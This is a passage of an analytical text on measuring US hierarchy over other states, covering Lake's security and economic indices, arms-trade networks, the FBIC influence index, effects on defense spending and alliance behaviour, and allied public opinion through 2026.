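Suppose a country of 4 million people hosts 2,800 American troops. It is allied with the United States and with one neighbor that is not an American ally. It fixes its currency to the dollar. Its trade with the United States equals 30 percent of its GDP, and its trade with the other four powers equals 12 percent.

The scores also depend on the 1995 maximums. The maximum for troops is Panama's, at about 3.5 per thousand people (8,800 troops for roughly 2.5 million people). The maximum for alliances is 1, and the other maximums below are assumptions. The currency steps are scored from 0 to 3.

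| | Value | Highest in 1995 | Value ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops per 1,000 people | 0.7 | 3.5 | 0.20 |
| Alliances | 1/2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| **Security** (sum) | 0.70 | 2 | **0.35** |
| Exchange rate | 2 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Net trade, % of GDP | 18 | 45 | 0.40 |
| **Economics** (sum) | 1.07 | 1.33 | **0.80** |

If the American garrison doubled, the security score would rise from 0.35 to 0.45. If the treaty with the neighbor lapsed, the score would rise to 0.60, even though Washington had done nothing. With these maximums, a country that hosts no American soldiers but whose allies are all American allies would score 0.50, half of Panama's score. Nearly every country in the Americas and Western Europe had the top alliance score in 1995, so most of the differences in their security scores come from troops.

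The economic score can also change when a country's trade with the United States stays the same. If the invented country's trade with China grew by 21 percent of GDP, its net trade figure would fall below zero and its economic score would drop to 0.50. That may be right if a second big trading partner makes American pressure easier to resist. But the formula subtracts only trade with permanent Security Council members, so the same growth in trade with Germany or Japan would not change the score.

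### Rankings and regions

In 1995, Panama ranked first in security hierarchy and Canada ranked first in economic hierarchy. Both scores were generally high around the Caribbean. Of the 13 countries that had merged their currencies with the dollar by 2000, eight were in Central America or the Caribbean. In Lake's regional scheme, North America was the only region where most countries traded more with the United States than with the other four powers combined. The region's economic scores fell sharply from the mid-1970s to 1990 and then recovered.

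In East Asia, security scores peaked during the Korean and Vietnam wars and were far below Western Europe's by 1973. Economic scores there rose until the early 1970s and then leveled off. South Asia, southern Africa and the former Soviet Union had almost no American security hierarchy in any decade. In the Middle East, the security score was above zero only in the 1950s and after 1990.

Lake kept each region's membership constant, so his Western European average includes countries that belonged to the Soviet bloc until 1989. These countries lower that average during the Cold War, when American security hierarchy over the countries west of the Iron Curtain was about as high as in South America.

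Lake concludes that American hierarchy was surprisingly stable, with security scores fairly constant from about 1970 and economic scores rising in most regions from the mid-1980s. *Rules and Enforcement* finds instead that the worldwide averages of both scores fell steadily from 1950 to 2000. Much of the disagreement probably comes from decolonization. Dozens of new states entered the data in those years, mostly in regions with low scores, and they would lower a worldwide average even if the United States had lost no authority over any state. The fall in the worldwide averages is therefore poor evidence of American decline.

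### Allies without treaties, and Canada

Israel, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait have depended heavily on American protection, but none has a formal defense treaty with the United States. The alliance indicator counts only formal treaties, so all three score zero on it, as Lake acknowledges in a footnote. Israel, which has hosted few American troops, scores close to zero on security as a whole. The near absence of American hierarchy in the Middle East in Lake's data is therefore partly a result of the coding.

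Errors in the other direction are also likely. Mexico belonged to the Rio Pact until 2004 and would have had a high alliance score for most of the period, though it refused to break relations with Cuba in 1964.

Canada's ranking as the most economically subordinate country is odder, because its dollar had officially floated since 1970 and its central bank set its own interest rates. Eleven countries had merged their currencies with the American dollar by 1995, which gave each a full 1 for the exchange rate before trade was counted. Canada had a full 1 for trade, so to rank above all eleven it must also have scored something for its exchange rate. Either the coding treats the Canadian dollar as loosely tied to the American one, or floating currencies score more than zero.

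Geography explains much of Canada's trade. Most Canadians live close to the US border, and the US economy is more than ten times as large as Canada's. Lake argues that when a government fails for many years to diversify its trade, it tacitly accepts the dominant state's influence. Canada fits this argument poorly because its government tried to diversify. In 1972 it adopted the Third Option, a policy to reduce dependence on the United States, but Canadian trade remained overwhelmingly American. A failure to diversify can therefore result from geography rather than acceptance of a neighbor's influence.

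### From hosting troops to accepting authority

Better data could correct errors about particular countries. The harder problem is that all four indicators measure ties between states rather than beliefs.

In spring 2008, *International Security* printed a letter from Paul MacDonald challenging Lake's 2007 article, together with Lake's reply. MacDonald later developed the network account of brokers and their connections. An index of treaties, garrisons and currency rules would mostly miss the informal practices he emphasizes in *Embedded authority*.

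In an article published the year after the exchange, Lake defends the indicators by arguing that the ties they count are more or less discretionary. A government can ask foreign troops to leave, look for other allies or let its currency float. If it does none of these things for decades, and even builds the foreign troops into its own defense plans, Lake thinks it has probably come to regard the dominant state's influence as legitimate.

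This inference is reasonable for Belgium or Denmark, but it depends on conditions that the index does not measure, such as whether the government could safely have asked the troops to leave. The same formulas would give high scores to some relationships that few people would call authority. In late 2007 about 170,000 American troops were in Iraq, a country of some 28 million people. That is about 6 troops per thousand people, well above the ratio in Panama in 1995. On the assumptions used above, Iraq would have had a security score of 0.87 even without an alliance, at a time when insurgents were killing American soldiers every week.

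The troop formula would give a similar result for East Germany if it were applied to the Soviet Union. In the late 1980s, East Germany had around 340,000 Soviet soldiers for a population of 16 million, about six times Panama's rate.

Lake could fairly answer that he designed the measures for the United States between 1950 and 2000, and that he excludes purely coercive relations. But researchers must then settle the hard question of which relations are coercive before they calculate the scores. The index is better described as a measure of how deeply a state is tied to the United States. High scores identify where American authority is most likely to exist, if it exists anywhere. The lower defense spending of high-scoring states does not prove that they accept this authority, since a protected state could save that money without feeling any duty to its protector.

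### Hierarchy in the arms trade

One way to find allies without treaties is to see who buys weapons from whom. Beardsley, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchy and the Provision of Order in International Politics*, began by sorting states into communities whose members traded more arms with each other than with outsiders, using records of major arms transfers from 1960 to 1999. Arms deliveries are irregular, since a country that buys fighter jets may buy nothing more for years while still needing parts and maintenance from the seller. The method therefore links each state's position in one year to its position in others.

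They then measured how unequal each community is, using

hierarchy = Σ(*C*max − *C*i) / (*N* − 1).

*N* is the number of states in the community, *C*i is how central state *i* is to the arms trade, and *C*max is the score of the most central state. A state is central if it has strong ties to many others, directly or through intermediaries. In a community of five where one supplier scores 1 and four buyers score 0.2 each, the four gaps of 0.8 add up to 3.2, and dividing by 4 gives a hierarchy of 0.8. If one buyer becomes a second major supplier with a score of 1, hierarchy falls to 0.6. If all five states have equal scores, hierarchy is zero.

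In the results for 1999, Egypt and Saudi Arabia were in the American community however finely the researchers divided the world. Pakistan, Iran and Myanmar were always in China's. The American community was the most hierarchical, and the communities that included China were flatter.

This corrects one of Lake's main errors, but the score describes a whole community, so it cannot show whether Egypt is more subordinate than Saudi Arabia. It also leaves out garrisons and currencies, and the mechanism behind it is closer to leverage than to duty. An air force that flies American jets would have to retrain its pilots and mechanics and replace its missiles and spare parts to switch suppliers. Beardsley and colleagues borrow Lake's idea that subordinates see the arrangement as legitimate because they benefit from it, but switching costs would give the seller influence even if subordinates did not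 see it that way. Because the data end in 1999, the study also offers little evidence about China's later rise as a supplier or a power.

### Influence without a claim to authority

The Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity (FBIC) index covers more recent years. Moyer, Meisel and colleagues (2021), in *China-US Competition*, calculated it for all pairs of states from 1960 to 2020, and the version described in the Pardee Institute's *Formal Bilateral Influence Capacity* runs to the present. It multiplies two quantities, each scaled from 0 to 1:

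influence capacity = bandwidth × dependence.

Bandwidth is the volume of dealings between two states and is the same in both directions. Dependence is how much one state relies on the other, so it usually differs between them. The weights came from a survey of experts.

| Bandwidth | Weight | Dependence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total goods trade | 0.35 | Trade, as share of GDP | 0.28 |
| Shared international organizations | 0.19 | Aid, as share of GDP | 0.21 |
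| Trade agreements | 0.14 | Share of all trade | 0.16 |
| Military alliances | 0.13 | Share of all arms imports | 0.13 |
| Diplomatic representation | 0.11 | Share of all aid | 0.12 |
| Arms transfers | 0.08 | Arms imports, relative to military spending | 0.10 |

For example, Indonesia's bandwidth with China in 2020 was 0.462 and its dependence on China was 0.323, which multiply to 0.149. For the United States, the figures were 0.410 and 0.341, which multiply to 0.140. These products are then rescaled so that 1 is the highest influence any state had over another between 1960 and 2018, which gives 0.261 for China and 0.245 for the United States. Indonesia depended slightly more on the United States, but China scored higher because it had more dealings with Indonesia.

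According to Moyer and colleagues, China had more influence capacity than the United States in 33 countries in 1992, 67 in 2012 and 61 in 2020. It overtook the United States in Ghana by 2007, Ethiopia by 2009, Indonesia in 2011 and Pakistan after 2013. China's total score across all countries rose from about 3 in 1990 to more than 20 in 2020, while the American total stayed roughly flat. The values for 2019 and 2020 are estimates from a forecasting model, so small changes in those years mean little.

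The index's components favor China. Trade and trade agreements make up almost half of each side of the formula, which excludes troops and exchange rates, where the United States is strongest. Axios' *Mapping China's growing global influence* (2021) notes that the index also omits proxy forces and cultural influence. In 2000 China led mainly in a few isolated states such as Iran, Myanmar and Sudan. A country cut off from other partners by sanctions will depend heavily on those that still trade with it, even if it dislikes them.

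The FBIC index is intended to measure only the capacity for influence, so it avoids Lake's hardest problem but cannot show whether a state obeys. In 2020, for example, China put tariffs and other restrictions on Australian barley, wine and other goods during a political dispute. Australia did not make the policy changes China wanted, and by the end of 2024 China had lifted nearly all of the restrictions.

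Lake's published scores don't directly measure China's authority either, since China appears in them only as a rival whose trade reduces the American figure. Recalculating the index with China as the dominant state would be possible but awkward, because almost all of China's score outside North Korea would come from trade. China's only formal defense treaty is with North Korea, it stations very few troops abroad, and no country has adopted the yuan as its main currency.

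Djibouti, a country of about a million people, hosts some 4,000 American personnel, French, Japanese and Italian forces, and China's first overseas military base, which opened in 2017. It collects rent from both the United States and China. If all the American personnel counted as troops, Djibouti would score higher on the troop indicator for the United States than Panama did in 1995. It would also score on the same indicator for China.

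## Effects of subordination on defense spending, trade and war

Lake built his scores to find out whether subordinate states behave differently from other states. If they exchange some sovereignty for protection, they should be able to spend less on their own defense, and they should do some things for the dominant state that they would not otherwise do.

### Lake's four findings

Lake reports four effects of American hierarchy between 1950 and 2000. His *Data* page links to the files for his book *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) and groups the tests by what they compare.

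| Finding | What the test compares |
|---|---|
| Subordinates spend a smaller share of GDP on defense | Countries, year by year |
| Subordinates trade more, above all with fellow subordinates | Countries year by year, and pairs of countries |
| The United States more often helps subordinates in a crisis | Disputes and crises |
| Subordinates more often join a war that the United States has entered | Wartime coalitions |

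Lake reasons that a protected state can spend its money on things other than defense. It can also depend on foreign goods more safely, because the dominant state helps to keep trade secure. Two states under the same dominant state follow similar commercial rules and can ask it to settle their disputes, so they should trade with each other most. The dominant state has to rescue subordinates often enough to keep their trust, but not every time, since a guaranteed rescue would tempt them to pick fights. Joining the dominant state's wars is part of what subordinates give in return for protection.

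The trade result is partly built into the economic index, which rises with a country's trade with the United States as a share of its GDP. That trade also counts toward the country's total trade, so the index and total trade tend to rise together even if hierarchy has no effect. Comparing trade between pairs of other countries avoids this problem, but those pairs may trade heavily for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. France and West Germany were both American subordinates and traded heavily with each other, but they also shared a border and a common market. Neutral Sweden traded heavily with its neighbors without any American alliance.

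The finding about crises has a similar weakness, because the United States puts soldiers where it expects to fight. A North Korean attack on the South would have killed Americans within hours, so Washington had reason to respond whether or not South Koreans accepted its right to command. The United States has also fought for a country that scores very low on the security index. It had no alliance with Kuwait when Iraq invaded in 1990, but it sent about half a million troops to the Gulf.

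### How large the effects are

Lake's 2007 article found that subordinates spend less on defense. The difference is statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but significance does not measure its size. The political scientist Miles Williams reran the analysis for his course notes, *Rules and Enforcement*, and his results give a sense of how large the difference is. He controlled for wealth, democracy, military capabilities, other alliances and involvement in disputes, and replaced Lake's linear regression with a model better suited to spending figures, which are low for most countries and very high for a few.

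For defense spending, the coefficient on security hierarchy is −1.46, with a standard error of 0.50. In this model, each additional 0.1 on the security index reduces a country's predicted spending by about 14%. Given the standard error, the true coefficient probably lies between about −2.5 and −0.5.

Williams also tested whether subordinates start fewer militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. The coefficient on subordination is −0.96 (standard error 0.41), so each 0.1 increase in subordination corresponds to about 9% lower odds that a country starts a dispute in a given year.

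The table applies both coefficients to an imaginary country that, at a score of zero, would spend 4 percent of GDP on defense and have an 8 percent chance of starting a dispute.

| Security score | Defense spending, % of GDP | Chance of starting a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 8.0% |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 7.3% |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 3.2% |

These effects are large, especially for spending, but also very uncertain. At a score of 0.5, the model predicts that a country spends about 50 percent less than it would at zero, with a plausible range of 20 to 70 percent less. Williams's most striking result, that the chance of starting a dispute falls below 1 percent, applies to scores between 2 and 3, which very few countries ever had.

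Economic hierarchy predicts neither defense spending nor disputes. Its coefficients are 0.12 for spending and −0.21 for disputes, with standard errors of 0.24 and 0.20, so both could easily be zero. Lake found the same for spending. He suggested that he had measured economic hierarchy badly, or that economic subordination does not come with a promise of protection. For disputes, the coefficients on the security and economic indexes differ by 0.75, but the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.45, so it is unclear whether security hierarchy matters more.

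Subordination might also affect violence inside a country. Rebels who expect the United States to help their government could decide against a civil war they would probably lose. Some could turn instead to terrorism, which a small group can carry out without holding territory. American protection would then deter the opposition from civil war without reconciling it to the government. That would fit Lake's later account of rule through elites better than the idea of a bargain with the whole nation.

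### Free riding

An older explanation for low defense spending, which does not involve authority, is that a small ally may spend little because it expects a large one to defend it anyway. E-International Relations' *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?* describes this as the long-standing conventional wisdom, particularly about NATO. Some scholars add that stationing troops in an ally's territory makes the problem worse, since a protector with soldiers there cannot easily threaten to leave.

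American presidents have complained for decades that allies spend too little on defense. According to the Cato Institute's *Uncle Sucker*, which is critical of American alliances, US allies produced about 36 percent of the world's output in 2022 but accounted for only 24 percent of its military spending. Much of that gap comes from the United States, which accounted for nearly 40 percent of the spending with about a quarter of the output. Countries that were neither the United States nor its allies had roughly 39 percent of the output and 37 percent of the spending. Relative to their economies, the allies spent about 30 percent less than these countries did.

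Free riding and the contract view both predict this saving on defense, so defense budgets alone can't distinguish the two. On the contract view, the ally gives up control over some of its policies in return, while a free rider keeps its autonomy.

Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2017), in *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, use low defense spending to measure how much sovereignty a state has ceded to the United States. This is convenient for studying how hierarchies interact, but it assumes that an ally that saves on defense defers to Washington in return. An ally that saved the money but ignored Washington would appear just as subordinate as one that obeyed.

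Their findings are hard to reconcile with simple versions of either view. In their earlier work, hosting more American troops was associated with lower defense spending in most countries but higher spending in NATO members. American troops in neighboring countries were also associated with higher spending, although the three scholars had expected the opposite. Their 2017 article, which uses data from 1950 to 2005, finds that the effect of hosting troops depends on whether the neighbors host them too.

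One explanation for the NATO exception is that American commanders and the alliance's annual reviews pushed members to contribute more. If so, more hierarchy meant more spending because the dominant state wanted it. Another is that the United States sent the most troops to the countries closest to Soviet forces, which had their own reasons to arm. Free riding does not easily explain the exception, because it should have been easiest where the most American troops were stationed.

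Low spending can also be efficient. *Free Riding, Network Effects, and Burden Sharing in Defense Cooperation Networks* uses a computational model to study defense cooperation agreements between pairs of states. Such an agreement tends to raise both partners' spending, because it commits them to joint activities and lets each punish the other for shirking. But states spend less when their partners also have agreements with one another, possibly because they duplicate less of each other's work. For example, a country that uses a partner's training ranges may no longer need its own, which saves money without free riding.

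### Low threat, wealth and who becomes subordinate

A country in a safe neighborhood needs a smaller army whether or not anyone protects it. Most Latin American countries had the highest possible alliance score, and only Mexico bordered a great power, the United States itself. Williams accounts for ongoing disputes but not for the risk of future ones.

Low threat probably does not explain the whole difference. In data on 165 countries for the same fifty years, each additional percentage point in the yearly risk of a deadly dispute was associated with about 3 percent more military spending. At that rate, a country's risk would have to be about 25 percentage points lower than another's to halve its military budget, and most countries differ by less than that. This rough calculation combines two different models and attributes all of a country's safety to its neighborhood, while Lake would attribute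 some of it to the United States.

Wealth is a weaker alternative explanation for the low defense spending of American subordinates. Many of them were rich, but Williams finds that, after controlling for other factors, richer countries devote a larger share of their income to defense.

An ally's reliability may affect a state's defense spending more than the ally's authority does. From 1950 to 2001, states allied with democracies tended to spend less on their militaries, possibly because democracies are more likely to keep their promises. A state could trust such an ally and cut its army without accepting the ally's authority.

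The most serious problem is that countries did not become subordinate at random. Panama had the highest security score in 1995 and no army, which fits the theory, but it had abolished its army after American troops invaded and overthrew the general who led it. Japan's American occupiers drafted the constitution that renounced war, and American forces stayed after the occupation. US troops had been in Panama for decades before the invasion, but in both countries defeat by the United States led to low military spending. In a regression, this would appear as a benefit of subordination, though neither country had freely exchanged an army for protection.

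Costa Rica fits Lake's argument better. It abolished its army on December 1, 1948, after a civil war, and the Rio Pact came into force two days later. Within days, armed exiles invaded from Nicaragua. Costa Rica appealed to the pact's members, and an OAS commission helped the two governments reach a settlement early in 1949. Costa Rica has never rebuilt its army and seems to have relied on outside protection, although its leaders also had a domestic reason to abolish an army that might have overthrown them.

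### Comparing countries only with their neighbors

Researchers often account for regional differences by adding a control for each region, so that the regression compares Honduras with Guatemala rather than with Pakistan. Lake acknowledges in a footnote that when he does this, his hierarchy coefficients are typically no longer significant.

He does not count this against the theory. American subordinates cluster by region, as the theory predicts, so a regional control removes the effects of their shared subordination along with everything else neighbors have in common. In his view, the result shows how hard it is to separate the effect of a country's own subordination from that of its neighbors.

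This is a reasonable defense against the charge that the theory is false. An insignificant coefficient may only mean that countries within a region have scores too similar to compare usefully. For example, if nearly every country in Central America belongs to the same pact, the region has too few non-members to compare them with.

But this defense doesn't restore the evidence that the control removes. Western Europe and Latin America differ from South Asia in many ways besides their ties to the United States, and the regressions cannot show which difference matters. Other theories also predict that neighbors will resemble each other, because neighbors share threats, trade routes and history. The four findings are therefore good evidence that American subordinates behave differently from other states, but much weaker evidence that subordination causes the difference.

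Changes within the same country would be more informative. New Zealand lost its American security guarantee in 1986, after it barred ships that might carry nuclear weapons. Its defense spending fell during the 1990s, although it should have risen if American protection had been letting New Zealand save money. Spending probably fell because the Cold War had ended and no one was threatening the country. One case proves little, but a researcher could compare many countries that lost such guarantees with similar countries whose alliances survived.

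### NATO's 2025 pledge

NATO members have recently raised their spending pledges quickly. In 2011 the US defense secretary, Robert Gates, warned that the alliance faced a "dismal future" if Europeans did not contribute their fair share. Lanoszka notes in *Do Allies Really Free Ride?* that most European members still spent less than 2 percent of GDP on defense in 2014. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the members pledged to reach 5 percent by 2035, with 3.5 percent of GDP for core military needs and up to 1.5 percent for related purposes such as infrastructure and cyber defense.

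Trump had demanded 5 percent, so the pledge could be a case of obedience. NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, encouraged this reading when he told Trump, in a private message that Trump published, that Europe would pay and that it would be Trump's win. But if subordinates save on defense because they trust their protector, as the contract view holds, they should spend more when they stop trusting it. The theory can thus explain higher spending as either compliance or preparation for independence.

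Realists have a simpler explanation, which is that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the United States had become a less certain protector. The National Interest's *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma* argues that pressure to spend more works when allies believe the protector might abandon them and badly need its protection. That fits the differences among alliance members that faced the same American demand. In 2025 Poland, which borders Russia and Ukraine, was already spending more than 4 percent of GDP. Spain, at the other end of the continent, said that about 2.1 percent would be enough and refused to commit to more.

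This also fits free-riding theory fairly well, provided that free riding depends on a reliable protector. The theory would have fit poorly if European governments had kept their defense budgets low after they began to doubt American protection.

Observers may eventually be able to tell from a government's arms purchases whether it is obeying a dominant state or preparing for independence. A country that buys American aircraft and keeps them under NATO command remains dependent on the United States, however much it spends, while building its own satellites, air defenses and command systems would make that dependence easier to end. European governments have been doing both. They have kept ordering American F-35 fighters, while the European Union has set up a €150 billion loan program for arms that limits how many components can come from outside Europe and a few partner countries.

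### Following the United States into Iraq and Iran

In March 2003 the White House published a list of 49 countries, including the United States, that supported the invasion of Iraq. Apart from the United States, only Britain, Australia and Poland sent troops for the invasion itself. Seven countries on the list, including Panama, had no army. Costa Rica asked to be removed from the list in 2004, after its constitutional court ruled against the government's support for the war.

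Lake treats this symbolic support as a way to acknowledge the dominant state's authority. It could also be an easy favor. Six of the seven countries then waiting for the US Senate to approve their entry into NATO were on the list, and they had a reason to please Washington. Subordination was a poor predictor of support that was likely to require more of a country. Germany and Belgium hosted American troops but opposed the war. Canada, the top scorer on the economic index in 1995, stayed out. Turkey refused to let American troops cross its territory.

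The war with Iran is a harder case for the finding that subordinates follow their leader. The United States and Israel began it on February 28, 2026, after Washington had spent a year quarreling with its allies over tariffs and Greenland.

| Country | Mutual defense treaty with the US | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | No | Joined the opening strikes |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Secretly struck Iranian launch sites after Iran attacked it |
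| Britain | Yes | Refused the use of its bases, then allowed it for defensive purposes |
| Australia | Yes | Sent about 175 personnel to the Gulf |
| Canada | Yes | Stayed out |
| Spain | Yes | Refused the use of two bases for the war |

Israel and Saudi Arabia, the two countries in the table that attacked Iranian territory, score zero on Lake's alliance indicator. Israel had its own reasons to fight Iran and Saudi Arabia was responding to missiles and drones, so neither was simply following an American command. Their attacks would have been easier to predict from the threats they faced than from their place in an American hierarchy.

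Britain changed its position within days. Starmer (2026), in *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, told Parliament that Britain had deliberately stayed out of the first strikes and that he favored a negotiated settlement. By then he had agreed to let American aircraft use British bases. In his *PM statement on Iran* (2026), he said that Iran was striking British interests and that partners in the Gulf had asked for more help. He limited the permission to destroying Iranian missiles in storage or at their launchers. This reasoning does not depend on the United States having a right to British help.

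Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) casts doubt on whether Britain could keep defensive missions separate from the wider war. The arrangement seems to fit Krasner's argument, because Britain could help its ally and protect its own people while still professing the rule against unlawful attacks. Calling the missions "defensive" made the two look compatible.

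Spain's refusal is stronger evidence against a sense of duty, because it risked punishment. Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez appealed to international law, and Trump threatened Spain with trade sanctions. A realist could answer that the threat was less serious than it sounded, because Spain trades as part of the European Union and the United States could not easily single it out without a dispute with the whole bloc. The case would be stronger evidence against realism if Spain had refused while expecting to suffer heavily.

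By late July the United States was asking for help that benefited its allies more directly. It urged Britain and France to lead a naval coalition to secure the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil and gas, as McLeary and Webber reported in *Allies shrug as US pushes for Strait of Hormuz patrol* (2026). The allies wanted a ceasefire first. Ynet's *Europe resists US push for Hormuz patrol without a stable Iran ceasefire* (2026) added that they were wary because Washington had not consulted them before the war. About six months after the first strikes, fighting had resumed and the United States and Iran were not holding talks, according to the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026).

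Realists would have expected governments to help where Iran threatened them and to avoid a costly war elsewhere, which is roughly what happened. Lake's finding implied that treaty allies would be more likely than others to join, at least symbolically. His claim is about averages, so this war counts against it but cannot refute it. The view of hierarchy as rule through elites fits somewhat better, since the governments of Spain and Canada did not need American support to stay in office and had to answer to voters.

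A contract theorist can reply that authority covers only some commands, and that allies who had no say in starting a war had no duty to join it. This reply is consistent with both the theory and the complaint about consultation. But a theorist who makes it only after allies refuse can explain any refusal. Testing the theory would require establishing beforehand which commands the allies thought the United States was entitled to give.

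## What people in subordinate countries think of the dominant state

Surveys in allied countries could show which commands people there think the United States is entitled to give. The contract view depends on what these people believe, because Lake holds that citizens confer authority by collectively accepting it. If most Germans or South Koreans believed that the United States had a right to direct part of their country's policy, a good survey should be able to detect this belief. Pollsters have studied foreign opinion of the United States for decades, but they have mostly asked about other things.

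Public opinion would matter even if citizens conferred no authority on the dominant state. Allen, Flynn and colleagues (2020) argue in *Outside the Wire* that leaders have less room to bargain away sovereignty when their public dislikes that state. Realists can accept this, since an angry public makes it politically harder for a government to comply.

### Four attitudes that commentators confuse

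People can hold at least four separate attitudes toward a dominant state:

- Liking the country.
- Trusting its leader.
- Wanting its protection.
- Believing that it has a right to be obeyed, at least on some matters.

A dominant state is legitimate in the sociological sense only if people in the subordinate country believe it has a right to give orders, and few surveys measure this belief. Someone in Seoul might love American films, distrust the American president, want American troops to stay, and still deny that Washington has the right to tell South Korea whom to trade with.

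Opinions of a dominant state and of its leader can diverge widely. In 2017 about three quarters of South Koreans had a favorable opinion of the United States, but only about one in six trusted Donald Trump to do the right thing in world affairs (Wike, Silver and colleagues 2026, *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally*, Pew Research Center). Pew's *International views of the U.S. and its president are increasingly correlated* compares 23 countries and finds a much stronger link between the two opinions in Trump's second term than in his first or under Joe Biden. A low rating for the United States may therefore now largely reflect a low rating for Trump.

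Distrust of a leader is weak evidence that people reject his authority. Many Americans also distrust their president, but few conclude that he has no right to sign a bill into law.

### People who live alongside American troops

Allen, Flynn, Carla Martinez Machain and Andrew Stravers surveyed about 1,000 people in each of 14 countries that host American forces, including Germany, Japan, South Korea, Turkey and Kuwait. They ran the survey online between September and early November 2018, with samples that roughly matched each country's mix of ages, genders and incomes. None of the countries had active combat operations, so the results do not apply to places like wartime Iraq.

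The researchers asked respondents for their opinions of the American troops in the country, the American government and the American people. They then asked whether respondents, or their friends and relatives, had met American military personnel or earned money from the troops' presence. They left the questions about money until after those about opinions so that thinking about money would not influence the opinions.

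The table converts some of their results into odds. A value of 1.8 means people who had the experience have 1.8 times the odds of holding that opinion rather than a neutral one, after accounting for age, income, political ideology and other factors. A dash means the true effect could easily be zero.

| | Troops: positive | Troops: negative | US government: positive | US government: negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
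| Met US personnel | 1.8 | 1.3 | – | – |
| Friend or relative met them | 1.2 | – | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Earned money from the presence | – | 0.6 | 1.4 | – |
| Friend or relative earned money | 1.7 | 0.6 | – | 0.7 |

Among people who have met American personnel, both positive and negative opinions of the troops are more common relative to neutral ones. Suppose that among 100 people with no contact, 40 like the troops, 30 are neutral, 25 dislike them and 5 don't know. Among 100 otherwise similar people who have met American personnel, the model would predict that about 52 like the troops, 22 are neutral, 24 dislike them and 2 don't know. Most of the difference comes from people who would otherwise have had no strong view.

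Meeting American soldiers has no clear relation to what people think of the American government, which would give any commands. Most respondents had no contact with the troops and no income from them. In nearly half of the countries, this group's most common opinion of the American government was "very unfavorable". Outside Turkey, the same people were mostly neutral or mildly positive about the troops. They seem to have tolerated the bases despite a low opinion of the government that ran them.

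The effects of money seem to reflect self-interest more than duty, since someone whose cousin works at the base has a reason to want it to stay open.

The survey also cannot show that contact changes minds, because people who already like Americans may seek them out. Allen and colleagues reply that favorable views are also associated with friends' contacts, and people don't control whom their friends meet. This is weak evidence, since people tend to choose friends who share their views. Allen and colleagues' stronger argument is that in small towns such as Lakenheath in England, residents run into Americans at the supermarket whether they like them or not. Some people also seek contact because they are angry. An official at a base in Germany described bar fights that began when locals confronted soldiers about American wars.

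*Beyond the Wire* (2023), NSI's summary of a talk by Martinez Machain, reports that people are more likely to think badly of the American military if a serviceman has victimized one of their friends. Bases are often in areas where minorities live, but minorities were no more hostile than majorities.

Allen and colleagues expanded the project into a book, *Beyond the Wire* (2023), which recommends regulating contact between troops and locals rather than keeping them apart. They argue that the United States has entered a "Domain of Competitive Consent", where bases last only if host populations go along with them and rival powers may offer security of their own. A rival's offer resembles the outside option in Lake's bargain, and a public could compare two protectors' offers without feeling a duty to either.

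The 2020 article assumes, without testing it, that the American troop presence in Germany, Italy and Japan is consensual, because the three governments have repeatedly signed agreements on the troops' legal status.

### Opinion in 2026

Between February 8 and May 13, 2026, Pew surveyed people in 36 countries about the United States. The table gives percentages for four American allies.

| | Favorable view of the US, 2025 → 2026 | Confidence in Trump, 2025 → 2026 | US is a reliable partner, 2022 → 2026 | US considers interests of countries like theirs, 2023 → 2026 |
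|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 34 → 33 | 22 → 20 | 83 → 35 | 37 → 18 |
| Germany | 33 → 27 | 18 → 16 | 83 → 39 | 60 → 23 |
| Japan | 55 → 50 | 38 → 25 | 76 → 59 | 50 → 27 |
| South Korea | 61 → 45 | 33 → 22 | 83 → 57 | 38 → 21 |

The last two columns show larger falls partly because they start during Biden's presidency and so cover a change of president. The war with Iran also began during the fieldwork, and Wike and colleagues report that opinion of the United States worsened in some countries as the war went on.

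More South Koreans say the United States is reliable than say they like it, and only about a fifth think it considers the interests of countries like theirs. One would expect this pattern from people who depend on a protector but don't consider it fair. The pattern already existed in 2010, when 78 percent of South Koreans liked the United States but only 32 percent thought it considered their interests.

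Considering the dominant state reliable is also different from wanting its protection. A Canadian who answers "not reliable" may badly want American protection and fear losing it, or may no longer care about it.

Pew did not survey Denmark, which has been in a dispute with Washington over Greenland. YouGov found in early 2025 that 20 percent of Danes had a favorable view of the United States, down from 48 percent the previous August. *Home Alone* (Kobzová and Zerka, 2026) reports a poll of 15 European countries that the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, commissioned in May 2026. Majorities in all 15, including Denmark and Germany, thought the United States would not support their country if it came under attack. A growing number of people, especially in Denmark, France, Spain and Switzerland, saw the United States as a rival or an adversary.

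Across the 15 countries, 11 percent called the United States an ally, down from 22 percent in November 2024, and about half called it a "necessary partner", which suggests that many Europeans see the relationship as a matter of interest. They have not given up on it, since only 29 percent favored replacing NATO with a purely European organization and most expected relations to improve after Trump. But majorities in nearly every country were confident that at least some European countries would help them if they were attacked. If they are right, they have a better alternative to American protection than they used to, and the contract view predicts that they will accept less American control.

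Small changes in the wording of poll questions matter a good deal. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Europe's Call for Greater Independence* (2026) reports that 31 percent of EU citizens named the United States as the EU's most important ally, nearly three times the share who called it an ally in the other poll. The samples differ, but so do the questions. Respondents to the Bertelsmann survey chose the most important ally, while those in the other poll said whether the United States was an ally at all or something less. In the Bertelsmann survey, 58 percent mistrusted the United States, so at least some Europeans probably considered it both untrustworthy and important.

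National averages can also hide sharp divisions. In Israel, 96 percent of Jews and 19 percent of Arabs had a favorable view of the United States. In the European poll, the only parties whose supporters still saw the United States mainly as an ally were Law and Justice in Poland and Reform UK, both in opposition at the time. A contract between the dominant state and a whole nation should have supporters in more than one of that nation's parties.

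### Greenland

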